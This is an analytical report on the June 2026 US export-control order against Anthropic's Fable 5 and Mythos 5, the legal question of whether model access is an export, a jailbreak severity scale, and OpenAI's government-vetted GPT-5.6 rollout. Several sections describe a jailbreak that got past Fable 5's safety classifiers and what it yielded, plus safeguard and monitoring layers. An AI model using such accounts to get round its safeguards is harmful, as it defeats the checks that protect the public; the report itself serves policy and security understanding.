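Much of the administration's case reached the public through anonymous sources, but Lutnick signed his letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick feared the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying the letter. He relied on a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Lawyers disputed whether export law covers the remote use of a model at all.

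The stated risk was foreign spies, while the talks had been about a jailbreak. The two concerns are compatible, because a jailbreak could help a foreign intelligence service that had signed up for Fable 5. But Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. In July, he answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this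 was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the government does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company.

This testimony shows that officials claimed to have made an independent assessment, but not what it contained or whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out, about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Since then the only public report of CAISI's opinion has come from Anthropic, which wrote that the centre's researchers had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well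 of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. But Anthropic summarised their view in a sentence and gave no test results.

Representative Ami Bera also asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. This amounts to a penalty for declining a voluntary review and supports the critics who say the system is licensing in practice.

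### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's defence depended on what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers. On June 12, Anthropic described a request to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. In a fuller account on June 30, it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This matters because Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was Anthropic's main reason for withholding that model in April.

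Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Eight models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded from this that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

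Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the controls lifted. But one outside expert, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, agreed with the company after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

The tests are good evidence that the report contained little an attacker could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the risk from the technique itself, because someone might have developed it further and extracted more than the Amazon researchers did. Officials had to decide on Friday without knowing whether that was possible.

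### Whether Anthropic contradicted itself

In April Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking skill, but in June it defended selling one with the same skill to the public. Sacks argued that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then, when someone found a way to reach it, put its consumer product ahead of safety. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, said that if a company describes its product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

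Sacks used the word "cyberweapon" to describe what Anthropic wanted. Amodei's essay had compared today's models to aircraft, and only more powerful future models to nuclear materials that people could turn into weapons. But the criticism does not depend on the word, because Anthropic had said publicly and plainly that a model like this was dangerous.

The two positions are nevertheless consistent. The April warning concerned a model that would build exploits for any user. Fable 5 was supposed to pass requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. Anthropic still held both positions on June 30. It wrote that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 offered attackers nothing unique.

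The second claim depends on how good the safeguards are. Anyone who accepts the April warning has reason to expect more harm if they fail, and so to treat a gap in them as urgent until its size is known. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Officials were judging what the model could do without its classifiers, while Anthropic was judging what had got past them. Anthropic's comparison is the better guide to the harm the known bypass could do, but the officials' comparison shows how much harm a wider bypass could allow.

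Later events favour Anthropic on this particular bypass. By June 30 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and the government let the model return with a classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Earlier, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider that impossible with current methods, and Anthropic warned that applying such a standard to every developer would stop all new releases.

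None of this explains why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access to its hacking skills without the safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. Covering it makes sense if officials were worried about foreign organisations among those users, and Anthropic's argument about a minor bypass did not address that concern.

Amodei was also consistent in asking for a power to block models and then objecting to this order. The proposal called for independent tests and protection against arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic complained on June 12 that the government had acted without a transparent legal process. But Congress had not passed such a law, so officials who shared Amodei's view of the danger could only persuade the company or use powers written for other purposes.

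### Objections from security experts and Congress

On June 14, a group of cybersecurity executives and researchers led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, asked Lutnick and Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories that evening, including Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos. By June 16, more than 100 people had signed, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026).

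The signatories argued that the order did more harm to defenders than to attackers. SC Media reported that they wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled security reviews of code, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could do similar work.

The letter's signatories also described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This went further than Anthropic's own defence and is hard to reconcile with the company's claim to have the strongest hacking model in the world. Earlier tests of Mythos Preview by AISI and Epoch AI suggest that the letter was more accurate about finding flaws than about exploiting them. The signatories' argument about the jailbreak does not depend on this broader claim, because a model could be uniquely good at hacking and still have revealed nothing special in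 this case.

Four members of the House of Representatives, the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked the department twelve questions and requested answers by June 26. They took no position in the letter on whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

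Among other things, the members wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and know who had prepared them. They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard. They also asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concern, whether they had given the company a chance to fix the problem, and what would have to happen before the public could use the model again. In testimony the following month, Kessler answered some of the questions about procedure but not the technical ones.

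### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order. The talks had reached an impasse by June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the two sides kept negotiating. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still working with officials on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

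Ordinary customers had no access to Fable 5 for eighteen days. It returned with one new classifier, which targeted the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that anything it missed would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more interruptions to harmless coding and debugging, even though the gap it closed had, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing dangerous.

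Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It said it would assign staff to work with the testers, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

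Anthropic presented these promises as its own commitments and did not specify in its announcement which of them, if any, the government had demanded. The announcement set no minimum period for the tests and did not give officials a veto. Lutnick's public explanation, quoted by Bove, was that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is too vague for another developer to know what it would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

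### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
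|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

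The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, for example when nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0, which makes marginal risk the deciding factor. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

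By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0, or harmless, since Anthropic reported that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic was under pressure over this jailbreak when it helped write the scale, which is a reason for someone else to check the scores. The principle is still sound, because recalling one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another.

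The scale would have been harder to apply on June 12 itself, when officials allowed 90 minutes. Scoring breadth requires trying the technique on many other tasks, and scoring capability gain requires running the comparison with other models. The draft also leaves open who makes the assessment when a developer and the government disagree, and whether the model stays online in the meantime.

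## Whether export law reaches the use of a model

Suppose a French engineer in Boston on a temporary work visa asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in some code and reads the reply. The model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and the engineer receives only text, not any part of the model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to allow this. The department was using its authority over exports, so the order could cover the engineer's prompt only if something in the exchange counts as an export to France.

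### The legal instrument

The department's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president broad power over exports of dual-use items. Unlike earlier export statutes, the act has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, where each item has a classification number. American items not on the list can still need a licence because of who will use them or for what purpose (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

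The bureau can impose such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, which is confidential and takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

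The letter to Anthropic required a licence for any export of the two models, "including deemed export", to any country or any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the regulations, so the requirement would not have applied to a French engineer with a green card.

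*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examined the two provisions that the letter cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant for military intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The bureau can also act when there is an unacceptable risk of such use. France is not on the list, but the government could argue that a Russian intelligence officer might open an account under a French name. The essay still found the citation odd, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick had turned a rule about particular users in particular countries into a ban on all foreign nationals, without explaining which intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also did not restrict Americans, although a spy could pose as one.

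The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. As reproduced by FindLaw, it lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls, for instance by notifying an exporter that it needs a licence. This helps the government, because Congress expressly allowed a notice to a single company. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which provides for an interagency process and a period for public comment. In a June 18 letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. The department could answer that interim controls exist for cases too urgent to wait, but on a stricter reading, officials have to identify the technology before imposing them.

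Neither provision settles whether letting someone use a model is an export. That depends on what, if anything, passed from Anthropic to the engineer. It could be the weights, the particular answer the model gave, or access to the model.

### The weights

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Under the deemed export rule, a release of controlled technology or source code counts as an export to the recipient's home country. If Anthropic gave the engineer a copy of the weights in Boston, the government could reasonably call that an export to France. The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

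An engineer who sends a prompt to a model never receives its weights, so an export control on the weights does not cover ordinary customers. Rozenshtein added that such a control might keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The new entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 reporting rules. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but it formally removed the entry only on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations therefore still listed model weights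 when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, though the bureau was not enforcing the entry. Even if enforced, the entry would not have applied to the engineer's prompt, because it controlled model weights.

### The answer

Anthropic clearly released the reply, since the engineer received it, but it is unclear whether the reply was controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of items they cover. Rozenshtein thought this arguably included some of a model's answers, such as those that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks. If the engineer had got past the safeguards and obtained instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, the government would have a plausible case.

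Most answers are ordinary, such as an explanation of a mistake in a billing program. To justify a ban on all answers, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous ones from foreign users, which was in dispute in June. The Harvard essay raised another difficulty, which is that Lutnick's letter restricted the models by name without specifying any type of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build. Answers that nobody has yet requested are at most potential access to technology, and the bureau has said that potential access is not a release.

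### Access to the model

Only a theory that treats access to the model as the export would cover every prompt. That theory has the least support in the bureau's guidance. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code.

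The bureau's treatment of cloud services supports the same conclusion. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that in 2009 the bureau decided the regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. In several opinions, the bureau also said that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as the users cannot download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The engineer's use of Fable 5 meets those conditions unless the reply itself contains controlled technology.

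The government's best answer is distillation, through which a foreign laboratory can gain some of a model's abilities without having its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". If export controls are meant to keep certain capabilities from adversaries, a rule that covers only possession of the technology leaves a large gap.

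The Harvard essay countered with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The possibility of distillation therefore seems a weak reason to treat ordinary use as a release. Distillation also takes many prompts, and the engineer sent only one. Limits on volume, or on customers connected with rival developers, would address the danger more directly than a ban based on nationality.

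Another argument for the government is that the order was cautious. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless described it as a conservative step that stopped the deemed export first and left the technical merits for later, and found this argument persuasive. It is a good argument about timing, but it depends on there having been a deemed export to stop.

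Even if access counts as an export, the regulations exempt published software, which includes software that its maker has distributed widely. The Harvard essay called this a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was on sale to the public. But claiming to have published Fable 5 would be awkward alongside the company's other defence, that no customer ever received it. The case for exempting Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, is weaker.

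The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the order was also unworkable. People can easily disguise their location, and nothing in the order stopped an American colleague from running the engineer's prompt and passing on the reply.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American startup that makes litigation software, sued the government on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, and that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions shields from government control. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would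 seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Anthropic did not join the case.

No ruling or dismissal has been reported. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so it has grounds to argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the department might impose such controls again.

Legion would find it hard to win even if the case went ahead, because courts tend to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, as Cremean found. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* suggested that Anthropic would have a problem of its own if it sued, because Amodei's recent call for a power to block models could make the officials' alarm look reasonable. That might influence a judge deciding whether the government overreacted, but it has little bearing on whether a reply to a prompt is an export.

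### Bills and rules on remote access

Congress was already working on remote access before the order. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access. In the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors of the Senate version said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access".

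Rozenshtein took the House vote as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover foreign use of American online software. The government could answer that legislators often pass bills to remove doubt, and that one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

The two versions of the bill would treat the engineer differently. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers any foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location. The Senate version covers only rented computing power (infrastructure services) used by people from China and other listed countries, according to Congress Docket's summary, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress on June 25 to pass the bill,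 and there is no sign that the Senate has voted since.

In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the bill. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status | Would it cover the engineer's prompt? |
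|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 framework | Weights of the largest closed models | Unenforced from May 2025, removed November 2026 | No |
| House bill | Remote use of controlled items by foreign persons | Passed the House in January 2026 | Probably, if the bureau restricted the model |
| Senate bill | Rented computing power for users from listed countries | No reported vote | No |
| November 2026 rule | Chips for data centres that serve certain foreign companies | In force | No |

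The November rule leaves open whether export law reaches the use of a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to chips and servers but does not mention access to models. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

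The department has not given up its claim either. When Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations on June 26, the letter said a licence would "no longer be required" for exports to them, "including deemed exports and reexports", as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. The department would not need to waive a licence requirement if giving those organisations access to the model were not an export.

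### Which models to control

If export law does cover remote use, officials still have to choose which models to restrict. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Under a capability test, a regulator asks whether a model has a sensitive ability, such as building exploits. Under a marginal-risk test, which Hoefer calls the incremental-risk approach, the regulator asks whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. If the engineer got Fable 5 to write an exploit that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could also write, that would count against Fable 5 on the capability test but not on the marginal-risk test.

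A developer's warning about its own model mainly supports control under the capability test. In April, Anthropic described at length what Mythos Preview could do, and an official could cite that description without examining any other model. To show marginal risk, the developer would also have to compare its model with everything else available, and that comparison goes out of date as competitors catch up. Anthropic made such a comparison on June 30, when it called Mythos 5 better at hacking than any other model, so its statements support controls on an unrestricted Mythos 5 under either test. It denied that Fable 5 with its safeguards posed any marginal risk.

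The capability test is also easier to run, because testers need one model and a fixed set of tasks. CAISI already does this kind of work. A marginal-risk test requires current knowledge of what models and ordinary hacking tools around the world can do, including Chinese models that anyone can download. Hoefer questioned whether the agencies have that expertise, and expected them to lean towards the capability test because it is more convenient. Trump's June 2 order already uses a capability test for its classified threshold.

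The drawback is that nearly every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. Controls on abilities that are already widespread burden American companies and their allies while denying adversaries little. The counterargument is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of marginal risk may act too late. This is a stronger reason to control downloadable weights than Fable 5, because Anthropic hosts Fable 5 and can cut off access if new evidence appears.

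The statute that Lutnick cited tends to favor judging a technology by its marginal risk. When officials identify an emerging technology under § 4817, they must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. A Chinese model with the same ability would count against a control under the first and third factors. Cremean, writing before the order, applied the three factors to AI software in general and concluded that many controls on it would be ineffective.

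### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had a similar argument about encryption software in the 1990s. The government at first treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to send it abroad, even over the internet. Software companies made a marginal-risk argument, objecting that foreign customers could get equally strong products elsewhere. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued on free speech grounds, and a panel of a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they ruled, the government relaxed the controls on most commercial encryption and on published source code.

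Controls on intangible code survived those disputes in a much weaker form, and the Supreme Court never ruled on them, so the government's power to control such code is less settled than Hoefer concludes. The precedent also fits Fable 5 imperfectly, because Bernstein wanted to publish source code that people could read and copy, while Anthropic's customers receive only answers. A free speech claim would be easier to make for the engineer's reply than for the model that produced it.

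In both disputes the government eased its controls before the courts had settled the question. But the encryption dispute left companies with published rules on what they could export. AI developers have no such rules on access to their models, and R Street warned that this administration or a later one could use the same kind of order against any of them.

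## OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request, June 2026

Anthropic warned the public about its models' hacking skills, and the government then restricted the models. OpenAI had similarly skilled models in the spring of 2026 but described them more calmly. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). If warnings like Anthropic's prompted the restrictions, OpenAI had a good chance of avoiding them. It did so for about two months, but in late June officials asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers they had approved.

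### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI sold its models with safeguards to everyone. In February 2026 it started a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that let people who could show they were defenders get past some of those safeguards. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria for access and automate them over time. This argument applied to Project Glasswing, although the post did not mention Anthropic.

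Individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). People who wanted the least restricted models also had to show that they worked in cyber defence. An identity check cannot establish what someone intends, so OpenAI monitored how members used the models. It warned that it might limit the permissive models for customers whose activity it could not see well, such as those using them through another company's platform. From June 1, individuals with the most permissive access also had to protect their accounts against phishing, since a stolen account would give a thief the same access.

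OpenAI described three levels of access on May 7 in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

| Level | Who could use it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Reviewing code, ranking flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group protecting critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on systems, including penetration testing |

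OpenAI demonstrated the access levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The version with Trusted Access wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into a test machine. Even at that level, OpenAI blocked tasks such as stealing passwords and writing malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

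OpenAI had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and it was not meaningfully better at hacking. OpenAI was therefore already selling the same underlying skill to the public in GPT-5.5, behind safeguards. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in hacking skill.

OpenAI took a calmer tone even though its model was not much weaker than Anthropic's. The two companies disagreed about how far to trust safeguards and who should choose the defenders given access, and Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach when it released Fable 5 in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that the company was working on a formal programme to vet users.

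### Ten days of different treatment

On June 22, ten days after the government's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. OpenAI also announced more partnerships with organisations abroad, including in Japan, South Korea and the European Union. At the time, Anthropic could not serve its two strongest models to any foreign national. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the White House did not respond to its questions, and mentioned reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic.

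Officials may have treated the two companies differently for less personal reasons. A two-point lead in reproducing known flaws is weak evidence of the ability to build new attacks, which had most worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview. OpenAI also gave its model only to vetted users, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in a similar way and officials had still acted against it. The difference in treatment ended before the week was over.

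### The request and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman talked to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware cited sources who described the call as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 without approval.

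The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked out how to test new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Officials were worried about security. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for such models. The source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general. A White House official told Quartz (2026) only that the administration was working with developers on "shared approaches for addressing the challenges of scaling this technology". Lutnick had been more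 specific in his letter to Anthropic, which cited the danger of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence.

The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies and covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the small, fast Luna. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it submitted names and the government gave feedback. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. Most of the reporting supports this last account, in which officials could veto a customer rather than just see the list.

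OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

### What OpenAI said about the model's hacking ability

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks. The highest rating is Critical. OpenAI later explained that in cybersecurity, a Critical model with suitable tools and access can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance.

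OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rated all three models one level lower, at High, for hacking risks and for biological and chemical risks. Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but never assembled a full working one.

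This does not establish that Sol was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's model had produced its many Firefox exploits with some of the browser's defences removed, whereas OpenAI was testing for a complete attack. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on another test, ExploitBench, while writing about a third as many tokens. Quartz reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5. OpenAI's rating of the model as less than Critical and officials' description of it as "Mythos-like" could therefore both be right, because OpenAI was applying a fixed threshold while officials were comparing it with a particular model.

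OpenAI also admitted that its thresholds could not cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools. It cited this uncertainty and the model's generally improved abilities as its reasons for stronger safeguards and a phased release. The company therefore chose some of the caution itself, though the list of approved customers was not its idea.

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, and classifiers checked answers as the models wrote them. In riskier cases, the system could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and OpenAI could then examine the user's wider activity for signs of persistent abuse. The company had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, though this does not show how many remained undiscovered.

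### OpenAI's objection and the wait for clearance

In the post announcing the preview, OpenAI objected that a process like this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman made a narrower complaint on X. According to teiss, he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

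The objection was strongest where it concerned defenders. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders a chance to repair their systems first. It warned that this opportunity might shrink as models improved. On that view, delaying a release harms security. A two-week delay probably did little harm, though, since vetted defenders could still use GPT-5.5 and some could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

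OpenAI said it agreed to the request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process under Trump's June order. It had another obvious reason to agree, because the Commerce Department had just forced a competitor's models offline in a letter signed by Lutnick, who had taken a personal interest in GPT-5.6. No public account shows that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, but the company would have known it was possible.

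CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light", and OpenAI announced that it would release the models two days later. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

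The official was right about the law, since the June order gave the government no power to approve a release. But OpenAI had said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and it plainly preferred not to. A company that waits for officials to finish testing before it sells its product is treating their agreement as necessary, even if the law doesn't require it.

All three models went on general release on July 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". His comments suggest that the testing involved real technical work. Outsiders would need the test results and a list of what OpenAI changed to judge how much safer the changes made the models.

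### A request compared with an order

The government had far less legal hold over OpenAI than over Anthropic, but it got a restriction of similar length.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Commerce Department letter requiring an export licence | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Stated penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil | None |
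| Access at the start | No customers | About 20 companies |
| Time before general access | 18 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |

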